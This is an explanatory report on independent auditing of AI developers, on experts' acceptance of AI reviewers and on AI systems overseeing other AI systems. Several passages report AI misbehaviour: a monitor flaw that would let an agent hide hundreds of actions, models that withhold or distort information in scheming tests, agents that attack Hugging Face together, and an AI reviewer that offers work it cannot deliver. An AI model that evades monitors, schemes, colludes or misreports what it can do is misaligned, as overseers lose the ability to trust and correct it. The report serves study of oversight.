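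OpenAI can also request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can explain how a redaction affects its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. A reader might learn that Apollo doubts OpenAI could detect a certain kind of deception, without seeing the test behind that view. Like Goldman's layperson, she would then have to judge Apollo's competence and honesty.

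Under an additional rule, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that someone switched off a monitoring system for ten days in October. If the system's logs show the gap, Apollo can report it, subject to redaction. If there are no logs, Apollo can report it only if OpenAI confirms the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can't publish what the engineer said. It can tell readers only that OpenAI refused an attestation and how the refusal limits the findings.

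How much they can infer from the refusal depends on how often OpenAI refuses to attest to true statements. For example, employees might make 100 damaging statements that Apollo can't verify, of which 80 are true and 20 are mistaken. OpenAI would rightly refuse to attest to the 20 mistaken ones. If it also refused five of the true ones, to protect real secrets, a refused statement would have a 20% chance of being true (5 of 25). If it refused 60 of the true ones, the chance would be 75% (60 of 80). Apollo's report could use the same sentence in both cases.

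Employees may know things they didn't tell the assessors, even if a report mentions no refusals. OpenAI selects the staff Apollo may speak to, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. The attestation rule may also discourage approved employees from speaking openly, because Apollo has to take an unverified statement to OpenAI before using it. If the approved group is small, managers could often guess who made the statement.

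The rule does have a good purpose. Employees can be wrong or repeat gossip, and a published error would be unfair to OpenAI and embarrassing for Apollo. A less restrictive rule could give OpenAI a fixed time to respond, then let Apollo publish the statement as unconfirmed with the company's reply. That would still protect OpenAI from rumours presented as fact.

Readers would learn more from Apollo's criticism than from its approval, as they would with a lenient audit reviewer. A report that no model had attempted subversion would cover only the selected models and periods, and only what Apollo could see.

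### Dependence without payment

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows that an evaluator can take no fee and still depend on the company for data. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. A team that couldn't spot the gaps would have written its report from the incomplete set.

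Even with the extra days, three people couldn't read everything, so they had AI agents do much of the analysis. They warned that the agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones.

OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, and METR and Redwood changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said nothing else important to their conclusions was removed, stood by the findings and praised the access they eventually received. They also acknowledged that their judgement in drafting, editing and redacting the report was shaped by the worry that a harsh experience might deter developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident.

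METR takes no payment from AI companies, though it doesn't pay for all the computing power it uses on their models. According to Jefferson Public Radio, METR has disclosed that this benefit and its work with non-public models "incentivize a cordial relationship with AI companies". Huising's health physicists had a similar incentive. An evaluator who offends a company may lose the access that makes her assessments valuable.

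During that investigation, METR and Redwood also ran a trial of embedded evaluation at OpenAI, from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI gave them access to code, documents and some technical staff, but accompanied them on site and kept the devices they used on the premises. The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that an agent could have used to hide hundreds of its actions.

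OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The trial was a success for OpenAI's engineers because two outsiders found faults that its own staff had missed. The public learned that OpenAI had weaknesses in July. OpenAI said it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this, so the public had to take its word.

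### When rivals test each other

A competitor has the necessary skill and doesn't need the company's fees. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's publicly available models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results in August. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were too willing to help simulated users do harm. OpenAI reported that Anthropic's Claude models refused up to 70% of questions in a test of whether models make up facts.

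Each company published criticisms of the other, so the exercise was probably not just an exchange of compliments. A rival has an obvious reason to look for faults, but it also has a reason to be lenient, because its own models will be evaluated in turn. INPO's visiting inspectors are in the same position. Companies that train models in similar ways may also share blind spots, such as a kind of deception that neither has thought to test for.

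The larger limit is access, because each company tested models that any customer could use and so couldn't learn what happened during the other's training or inside its offices. If OpenAI and Anthropic fear that METR's staff might carry secrets to a rival, they are unlikely to let the rival's own staff work in their offices. Competitors can therefore check some claims about released models, but they can't do the job that Amodei gave embedded evaluators.

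### A small pool of experts

Andrew Freedman, who leads Fathom, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent verification of AI, says the world has only a few dozen evaluation organisations. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on both nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators need expertise, so they will probably have crossed paths professionally with the people they assess.

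METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some of its people have close personal relationships with company employees. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, has questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that Miles Brundage, who leads the auditing institute AVERI, previously led policy research at OpenAI. Such a background helps an auditor know which questions to ask, and some former employees are tough on their old employer.

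A company and outside specialists who have worked together can also share a blind spot. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes research in which OpenAI and Apollo built tests for models that secretly pursue their own aims, then tried a way of training models not to do so. After the training, one model withheld or distorted information in 0.4% of tests, down from 13%. OpenAI and Apollo warned that models might have behaved better because they recognised the tests. Apollo knows this problem well, but if the two groups made the same wrong assumption in 2025, Apollo may not notice it in 2026. Having METR and Transluce examine related questions separately offers some protection.

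Some conflicts of interest are easier to prevent than those created by old friendships. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, point out that an assessor who used to work for an AI company may still own shares she can't yet sell, and another may hope for a job at the company she is assessing. They recommend that assessors who work with only one company rotate after a set period. The companies' idea is to bar evaluators from working at two companies at once, which would protect secrets but tie each evaluator more closely to a single company.

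### The White House accord and proposals for law

President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, on 29 September. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes problems. The board committee is useful because it gives an evaluator a body to report to that can overrule managers.

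The accord calls for independent reviews but doesn't name a common auditor or say how the reviews should work. It leaves the companies to develop standards together, and so to decide most of what the open letter was meant to settle. OpenAI presented its November agreements as part of its commitments under the accord, which calls for much less than Altman had promised.

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. At a rate of 0.05% of capital spending on general-purpose AI, a company spending $19 billion to $100 billion would contribute about $10 million to $50 million. The fund would remove the temptation to hire a lenient reviewer, which weakened peer review among audit firms. But a company could still refuse to let the fund's assessors in, or limit them to six weeks and a short list of people to interview.

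Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told Jefferson Public Radio that the companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants the law to require outside evaluations and to say how extensive they must be. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also listed embedded evaluators among the five elements he wanted in AI legislation. A law could set terms that evaluators now negotiate with each company, such as private interviews with staff and the right to disclose every redaction. It could also let an evaluator publish a harsh report without worrying that the company would refuse her access next time.

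## Do people accept an AI system as a reviewer of their work?

AI reviewers, like the agents that helped METR and Redwood Research analyse the Hugging Face break-in, could ease the shortage of qualified people, as long as the experts they review take the criticism seriously. Researchers who submit papers to computer science conferences already receive a lot of criticism from AI, and so do programmers.

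Accepting an AI reviewer can mean three things. A programmer may find its comment useful because it points to a real problem. She may change her code as the comment suggests. Or she may give the system the right to block her code until she satisfies it. She can do any one of these without the others. For example, she might find a comment useful but fix the problem in her own way, or make a pointless change because that is quicker than arguing.

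### Comments on reviewers' reports at ICLR 2025

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large machine-learning conference, received 11,603 papers for its 2025 meeting and assigned about four reviewers to each. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI system that commented on the reviewers' reports, not on the papers. The system looked for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and rude remarks. When one reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of AI models, the system pointed out that the paper already gave results for Llama 2, and the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

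The researchers chose about half of the roughly 45,000 reports at random. An hour after a reviewer submitted one of these, the system sent its comments, usually three or four. Reviewers revised 26.6% of the 18,946 reports that received comments, compared with 9.4% of those in the control group. This comparison may overstate the system's effect, since it leaves out 3,521 chosen reports that got no comments, mostly because they were already well written. But even if nobody revised any of those, the rate for all the chosen reports would be 22.4%, more than twice the control rate.

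Two AI researchers then compared the original and revised versions of 100 reports without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version in 89 cases. The sample included only reports by reviewers who had used more than 60% of the comments. The result is good evidence that taking the advice improved a report, but most reviewers took little of it. By an automated count, reviewers used about 18% of all the comments.

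The trial compared AI comments with no comments, so it can't show whether reviewers would have done more in response to a human editor's comments. Any message that arrives an hour after a reviewer submits a report might also prompt her to reread it. Reviewers also had no reason to fear the system, because Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues promised in their announcement of the trial, *Assisting ICLR 2025 reviewers with feedback* (2024), that only the reviewer and the conference's chairs would see the comments, and that these would play no part in decisions about papers. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one report in the comment group and 30.8% of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

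### AI reviews at AAAI-26

For its 2026 meeting, the AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. The system, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, examined each paper in stages, used code to check calculations, searched for related work, then criticised and revised its own draft. It gave no scores or recommendations.

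Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, collected 5,834 survey responses from authors and members of the review committee. Respondents rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. On a scale from −2 to +2, AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher for identifying technical errors and 0.61 higher for raising points the respondent hadn't considered. But they also thought AI reviews made too much of minor issues and were somewhat more likely to contain technical errors themselves. Overall, 53.9% judged the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not.

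The survey was voluntary, and a different mix of people rated each kind of review. Authors gave 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, so comparing the combined averages partly means comparing authors' views of human reviews with committee members' views of AI reviews. Looking only at authors' ratings avoids this problem, and authors preferred AI reviews more strongly than committee members did. Part of the reason may be that the human reviewers had also given their papers scores that could lead to rejection, and the AI system hadn't.

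More committee members said the AI reviews were useful than said the reviews had changed their minds. 13.8% said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it had not. Some of those who said it had not may have read a sound review that agreed with what they already thought.

Their opinions fit what is known about the system's accuracy fairly well. Biswas and colleagues had an AI model insert 783 errors into published papers, then checked how many the review system caught. It caught 76% of the errors in correctness but only 45% of those about a paper's significance. Weak judgement of novelty and significance was also the most common complaint in the survey's written comments. Another AI model decided whether each review had caught the error, and errors that researchers make by accident may be harder to spot than inserted ones. In *On the limits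 and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the Nature family of journals. They judged 81.8% of the points that only AI reviewers raised to be correct.

Participants at other conferences have reacted similarly. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026) reports that 92.1% of participants in pilots at two conferences in 2026 found AI feedback helpful. It also reports that 35.4% of theory-paper authors found gaps that took them more than an hour to fix, which is better evidence than a favourable answer on a questionnaire.

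### What programmers do with AI comments

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code in a pull request, which colleagues can discuss before anyone merges it into the main version. AI systems now comment on many of these requests, often with replacement code that the programmer can insert with a click. The website that hosts the code keeps both the comment and the final code, so researchers can see whether programmers followed the advice and don't have to ask them.

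Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Programmers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions from people and 16.6% of those from AI systems.

| Kind of suggestion | From people | From AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Improving working code | 59.2% of 20,166 | 16.8% of 53,501 |
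| Correcting defects | 53.7% of 616 | 16.7% of 33,019 |
| Sharing knowledge of the project | 75.8% of 2,038 | Too few to measure |
| Clarifying what the code is for | 51.0% of 1,354 | Too few to measure |
| Adding or changing tests | Too few to measure | 7.6% of 833 |
| Effects elsewhere in the system | Too few to measure | 6.5% of 658 |

Human reviewers had the most success with suggestions that drew on knowledge of the project, such as a recent name change or a local convention. AI systems rarely made such suggestions. That knowledge resembles the local knowledge that Huising's health physicists had and the biosafety officers lacked.

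Programmers adopted a smaller share of the suggestions from AI systems, but AI systems made more than three times as many, so the totals were similar, at about 14,600 from AI systems and 14,500 from people. A colleague who comments on everything will see a smaller share of her suggestions adopted than one who speaks up only when something is wrong. The two may do just as much good, but the one who comments on everything takes up more of everyone's time.

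An adoption rate also misses useful comments that the programmer didn't follow. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 AI suggestions that programmers had answered but not adopted. Of these, 28.7% were wrong or would have broken the code, which is a good reason to reject a suggestion from anyone. For another 24.0%, someone fixed the code differently, so the comment may well have identified a real problem. Only 10.2% were not adopted because the programmer preferred another style or design. But programmers left most AI comments unanswered, possibly for different reasons. Some of the "human" comments may also have come from AI tools, since people can paste AI comments under their own names.

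*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) covers several AI review tools and reports a gap at least as wide. Programmers changed their code after 60% of valid comments from people, but after only 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool. They were more likely to act on short comments that contained code. With one tool, they acted on 12.8% of comments they had asked for and 6.8% of those that appeared automatically. The least experienced programmers acted on AI comments five times as often as the most experienced, who are best able to judge them. Beginners may be worse at recognising bad advice, or their code may have more faults that an AI system can find.

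*Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) studied reviews by CodeRabbit, a commercial AI tool, and found that developers rejected 56.3% of those they replied to. Another 7.3% led to a discussion among the human developers, often because a reviewer thought the comment might be right and wanted a colleague to confirm it.

### When there is too much code for people to review

A company may adopt AI reviewers even if its programmers have a low opinion of them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within twelve months. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

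The company reached its target after ten months. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many human reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice the load. The share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%.

Human reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%, while the share approved without comment stayed at around half. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Waiting times fell, but mainly because fewer pull requests went to a person who would comment on them. Among those that did, the slowest tenth took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from 63 before the rush.

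He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a repair than with a new feature. But these measures can miss security holes, breakdowns and code that becomes hard to maintain. The company's customers, who had no say in the change, would suffer much of the harm from such faults.

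The company used AI reviewers because it had more code than its human reviewers could read and the AI reviewers were available. This didn't require the developers to trust AI review. A survey of how many companies use such tools would therefore tell us little about whether engineers consider the tools legitimate.

### The same verdict from a person or an AI system

Everyone at AAAI-26 knew which review came from the AI system, and that review also differed in content from the others. The ratings therefore reflect opinions of both the criticism and its source. A researcher can separate the two by showing people identical feedback and varying only its stated source.

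In *Same Feedback, Different Source* (2026), an experiment with people learning to program, 23 of the 50 participants who were told their feedback came from a human teaching assistant clearly disbelieved it. Participants in the AI groups mostly believed what they were told. A difference between the groups may therefore reflect annoyance at a suspected trick rather than a view about AI.

AI labels can also have little effect on how people judge work. *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) had people review code whose author had or hadn't used AI, according to a line of text above it. Each participant reviewed four pieces of code, two by senior authors and two by junior authors, with one AI user at each level. The author's seniority biased the reviews, but the disclosure of AI use did not. The study concerns AI as an author's tool, not as a reviewer, but it suggests that where everyone uses AI,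 an author's rank may influence people more than an AI label does.

Outside software, much of the research concerns hiring, where the people judged are applicants. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) cites *Putting a human in the loop*, which found, according to its title, that a human in the loop increased the uptake of automated decisions but decreased their accuracy. If this also holds for professional review, having a colleague sign off on an AI verdict could make experts more likely to accept it but make the verdict less accurate.

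Experiments with professionals do not seem to have tested whether they consider an AI reviewer legitimate. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) lists one in which 385 developers saw correct and incorrect code revisions labeled as human or AI work, but it measured whether they accepted the revisions. A direct test would show programmers the same refusal to merge their code, attribute it at random to a senior colleague or an AI system, and ask whether the objection is useful, whether they would change the code, and whether the reviewer should be able to block the merge until they do. Some of the refusals should be mistaken, because a programmer who defers to those as readily as to the sound ones has accepted the reviewer without making her users any safer.

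### Advice, approval and the power to block

Most of the evidence comes from settings where the AI reviewer could not block work. ICLR's reviewers could ignore the AI's comments without anyone objecting, and open-source programmers usually ignored the AI comments they received. AAAI did not let its system give scores or recommendations, and people made the decisions. These studies can show that experts find AI criticism useful and sometimes follow it, but they provide almost no evidence that experts would give an AI system the right to block their work.

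AAAI came closest, perhaps without intending to. Senior committee members could read the AI reviews when deciding which papers to reject in the first round. Authors rejected in that round received their reviews with the decision, so they couldn't answer mistaken criticism, whether from the AI or a human reviewer, before it counted against them. The nursing directors in Makkai and Braithwaite's study valued being able to correct an inspector's errors, and authors might still reasonably want the same chance before an AI review affects a decision.

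Some AAAI respondents objected on principle, arguing that AI reviews undermine the trust and human effort that give peer review its value. Someone could believe this and still admit that an AI review had found a mistake in her proof, so a more accurate system wouldn't answer the objection.

The company that He and colleagues studied went further than the conferences by letting some code through without a person's approval. Management made that choice, so it doesn't show that the engineers thought the system was entitled to decide. Engineers also have less reason to object to automatic approval than to automatic refusal, because a mistaken refusal delays their own work. They will complain about that delay, but users harmed by a mistaken approval may never learn that no person read the code. Experts might therefore accept an AI reviewer most readily when it approves work automatically, which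 is also where it poses the greatest risk to outsiders.

Many programming teams already let machines block their code by refusing to merge anything that fails an automated test. But colleagues wrote the test, and anyone can run it again and see why the code failed. An AI reviewer that rejects code because the design seems unwise is exercising judgement, and the programmer may want to know who takes responsibility for that judgement.

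### What a colleague has that an AI reviewer lacks

Programmers will work again with the colleagues who review their code. In *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (2024), engineers said they worked to meet their colleagues' expectations because they knew those colleagues would review their code, and that they valued recognition for good code. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) found that with an AI reviewer, engineers felt accountable to their own standards rather than to their team. They still felt responsible for checking the AI system's comments. Their own standards may be enough if they are conscientious, but review exists partly because even conscientious engineers are sometimes tired or in a hurry.

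Not everyone minded having an AI reviewer. One engineer was willing to consider a model like ChatGPT as long as the review helped him improve. He cared about the content of the review rather than its source, which is reasonable for advice he could check himself.

By Darwall's argument, better judgement alone wouldn't entitle an AI system to a programmer's obedience, and the programmer can't hold the system to account in return. Zhong and colleagues describe an AI system that had written some code and offered to move part of it into a separate pull request. When the human reviewer asked where the pull request was, the system replied that it couldn't create one. A human colleague who repeatedly offered things he couldn't do would lose the team's trust and perhaps his job. The company that sells an AI system can lose customers, but that is a weak penalty for one bad review.

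*Quo Vadis, Code Review?* (2025) argues that trust in code review has traditionally depended on knowing who was involved and what each person contributed. Its participants were especially doubtful about letting AI both write the code and review it.

The best reply is that human colleagues often fail to do what is expected of them. A reviewer with a reputation to lose may protect a friend or punish a rival, as the surgeons and auditors sometimes did, or may be careless. Thakkar and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment at another machine-learning conference, where two independent committees disagreed on about a quarter of acceptance decisions. An AI system can give the last of 22,977 papers as much attention as the first, and it doesn't depend on the author for referrals. AAAI respondents praised the AI reviews for their thoroughness and consistency, and their ratings of thoroughness varied less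 for AI reviews than for human ones. An author who has received a two-line rejection from a tired expert may prefer a long, impersonal review that addresses her argument.

Consistency helps an author only if the system is right. The assessment of reviews of Nature-family papers found that two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. An author who gets an unfair review from one AI system may therefore get a similar one from the next.

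Longer discussion hasn't yet made AI reviewers persuasive either. In the conversations that Zhong and colleagues studied, programmers made a related change in 19.1% of cases after a person had replied to an AI reviewer's comment, but in only 7.2% after a further exchange. Programmers probably argue most about comments they think are wrong, so the lower rate doesn't show that the discussion was useless. An AI reviewer that keeps answering objections can also wear people down, and a programmer who gives in for that reason hasn't accepted its authority.

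A company could supply some of the missing accountability by naming an engineer who must defend each AI refusal, hear the programmer's side and reverse mistakes. But the engineer would need time to read the code, and the company in He and colleagues' study had turned to AI review because time was short.

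## Can one AI system credibly oversee another of similar ability?

A programmer can reject a bad suggestion from an AI reviewer because she understands her own code. If an AI system wrote the code too, perhaps no person has read it, and anyone who relies on it has to trust one AI system's judgement of another.

### Why developers use AI to check AI

Developers use AI models to grade other models' answers, choose which answers a new model should learn from, and watch agents while they work. People can do all of this on a small scale, but Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that collecting people's judgements is slow and expensive, and that models' mistakes become harder to find as the models improve.

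A medical study illustrates how much there can be to review. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer doctors' questions and talk to simulated patients, then had the same models rank the results. The study needed 13,760 rankings, each comparing eight answers or conversations. At ten minutes per ranking, a physician would need about 2,300 hours, more than a year of full-time work. The researchers also planned for physicians to check the results, but that review was incomplete when they reported their findings.

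Speed matters when a monitor decides whether an agent may take its next step. An agent can forward a confidential file in seconds, so a person who reads the log the next morning can find the leak but not prevent it.

### How shared mistakes weaken a second check

Suppose a model makes a mistake in 10 of every 100 tasks, and a second model reviews all its work. If the reviewer misses 20% of the mistakes and someone corrects the rest, two mistakes remain. But suppose the two models learned from much the same text, and half of the first model's mistakes are ones the reviewer would make too. It always misses those five. It also misses 20% of the other five, which is one more, so six mistakes remain. In general,

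remaining errors = e × (s + (1 − s) × m)

where e is the first model's error rate, s is the proportion of its errors that the reviewer shares, and m is the proportion of the other errors that the reviewer misses. Here that gives 0.10 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.06.

An AI reviewer may catch 80% of an unrelated model's mistakes but only 40% of those made by the model it oversees. A developer that tests the reviewer only on the unrelated model could easily expect it to miss two of every ten mistakes, when it will actually miss six.

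More reviewers of the same kind hardly help, even if they are independent in every other respect:

| Reviewers | Mistakes left per 100 tasks, none shared | Mistakes left per 100 tasks, half shared by all |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 6 |
| Two | 0.4 | 5.2 |
| Three | 0.08 | 5.04 |

A less skilled second reviewer can be more useful than a more skilled one if it misses different errors from the first. Suppose the second reviewer misses 40% of all errors but doesn't share the first reviewer's blind spot. It would leave 2.4 errors, while a second reviewer like the first would leave 5.2.

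### Do similar models make the same mistakes?

Two good models will agree on most questions because both are usually right. Goel and colleagues therefore measured similarity with a version of kappa, a statistic that measures how much two reviewers agree beyond what chance would produce. Their version calculates chance agreement from the two models' accuracy.

If two models each answer 90 of 100 four-option multiple-choice questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on about 81 questions and both wrong on about one. When both are wrong, they have a one in three chance of picking the same wrong option, so chance agreement is about 81.3%. If instead both are wrong on five questions and pick the same wrong option on four of them, they are both right on 85 and agree on 89, so their similarity is (0.89 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813), or about 0.41. The full measure also uses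 the probability each model gives to every option, so a near tie doesn't count as a firm choice.

Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge whether 39 models' answers to difficult questions were right, without seeing the correct answers. They also gave the models the same questions in multiple-choice form to measure how accurate and how similar they were. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in its own family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version, the smaller Qwen model was right 41% of the time and the Llama model 51%.

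All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. Some of this reflected accuracy, since capable judges resemble capable models. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

An AI judge without an answer key has to rely on its own beliefs, so it will mark a mistake as correct if it shares the false belief behind it. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models for this reason, especially models from the same company. They underestimated stronger models because a judge can't give credit for a right answer to a question it gets wrong itself. An older model overseeing its more capable successor could therefore pass some mistakes and object to some good work.

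More capable models also seem to share more of their mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy, compared each model with others in its group from different developers, and found that similarity rose with accuracy. Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in all three collections they studied, the largest of which had 349 models. On a leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. Models from the same company shared more mistakes, but accurate models shared mistakes even when they came from different companies.

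These results come mostly from multiple-choice tests, where a faulty answer key would make good models appear to make the same mistakes. Difficult questions might also mislead every model in the same way, although Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. They acknowledge that their results are correlations. Showing that similarity causes the favourable scores would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable.

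Differences between models can also help in training. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on answers from smaller ones that had already learned the task. On average, the larger models' accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, above the smaller models' 79.2%. They gained more on tasks where the two models' mistakes had initially differed more. A weaker overseer can therefore help train a stronger model if it has learned things the stronger model hasn't.

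### Judges that prefer their own answers

A model is most similar to itself, so one would expect it to overrate its own work. Ansari and colleagues measured this with 620 questions from practising US physicians. For each answer, they compared the rank given by the model that wrote it with the average rank from the other seven judges. If the others ranked an answer fourth on average and the model that wrote it ranked it second, that model's bias is two places.

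All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places out of a possible seven. The bias ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The judges ranked the answers without seeing which model had written each one, and showing them the names reduced the bias slightly, by 0.09 places. The bias also persisted when the judges had no list of criteria. The models probably respond to something in the answers themselves, such as their style or kind of reasoning, so hiding the names wouldn't make them impartial.

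A model can also prefer its own answers because they are better. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above 99.4% of the competing ones, but the eight judges together also ranked Opus first more often than any other model. By the fairer measure, its bias was 0.97 places. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) warns that many earlier studies confused self-preference with quality, because they compared the scores a judge gave its own answers with the scores it gave other models' answers. It proposes comparing the judge's scores with trusted judgements of the same answers.

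Ansari and colleagues also compared the same answers, but used the opinions of other AI models as the standard. Without the physicians' review, nobody can tell how much GPT-5.6 Sol overrates its answers and how much the other models underrate them. Not all models favor their own answers. *UDA* (2025), which used another set of questions, reports that some judges overrated their own answers by up to 90% relative to other judges, while others underrated theirs by up to 38%.

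### Do judges from different companies help?

The obvious remedy is to have another company's model do the review. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested this with models whose developers let anyone download and run them. One model solved problems and another said whether each solution was correct. The researchers measured the benefit as

gain = accuracy of the accepted solutions − accuracy of all solutions

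In the invented example, the first model gets 90 of 100 solutions right. If the reviewer accepts all 90 correct solutions and two wrong ones, 97.8% of the accepted solutions are correct, a gain of 7.8 percentage points. If it accepts six wrong ones, the gain is about 3.8 points.

Lu and colleagues found that models gained least from checking their own solutions, somewhat more from checks by models in the same family, and most from checks by models in another family. Stronger models were less useful for checking their own work and more useful for checking other families' work. Checking helped most on mathematical and logical problems.

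The results for the strongest models are less encouraging. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, choose the better of two answers in 400 pairs. The three were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. To show what this costs, Hossain and colleagues estimate how many independent judges would provide as much information:

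effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. For these three, that is 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. Across all six of the strongest models in the study, judges from different companies shared errors about as much as Google's three Gemini models did with each other.

Strong models shared far fewer errors with weaker models than with each other. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to the six strong ones, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel's majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than that of three strong models alone (93.3%). On another 300 pairs, from a safety data set, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3% against 68.0%. Weaker judges make different errors, but also more of them, so a developer can't know which panel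 is better without testing both on cases with known answers.

Lu and colleagues studied whether one model catches another's mistakes on problems with definite answers, while Hossain and colleagues studied whether judges go wrong on the same comparisons. Their findings are compatible, because another company's model may review work better than the model that produced it and still share too many of that model's errors to count as an independent second opinion.

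A panel of AI judges can provide much less information than its size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families say whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. By one formula, the nine provided as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time. On two further data sets, the best single model beat the panel.

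Kohli took the majority opinion of 100 people as the right answer, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. Human annotators also share errors. Kohli's corresponding estimates for them were between 4.0 and 5.8 on the three data sets, which is more independence than the models showed, but people have an advantage on a test that counts the majority human opinion as correct.

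An AI overseer may share another system's errors even when the two are different kinds of AI. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another type of AI judge, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The study did not establish whether the cause was similar training, an overly literal reading of the instructions, or disagreement among the people who supplied the correct answers.

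### Remedies borrowed from human institutions

Evidence from 2026, including the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents, suggests that AI systems can also act together against the wishes of the people responsible for them. People have long faced the same risk from companies that fix prices and from inspectors who become too friendly with the firms they inspect. In *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026) collect the remedies people have developed and suggest an AI version of each. They describe their work as conceptual rather than empirical, so the evidence for most of the remedies has to come from elsewhere.

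One remedy is to separate those who do the work from those who oversee it. Idowu and colleagues suggest that the team that trains agents to perform well shouldn't also decide how suspicious an agent's behaviour must be before a monitor raises an alarm. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested a narrower separation, between a model's work and its own review of that work. They asked ten models to rate code and other actions, sometimes as a follow-up to the model's own work and sometimes in a new conversation.

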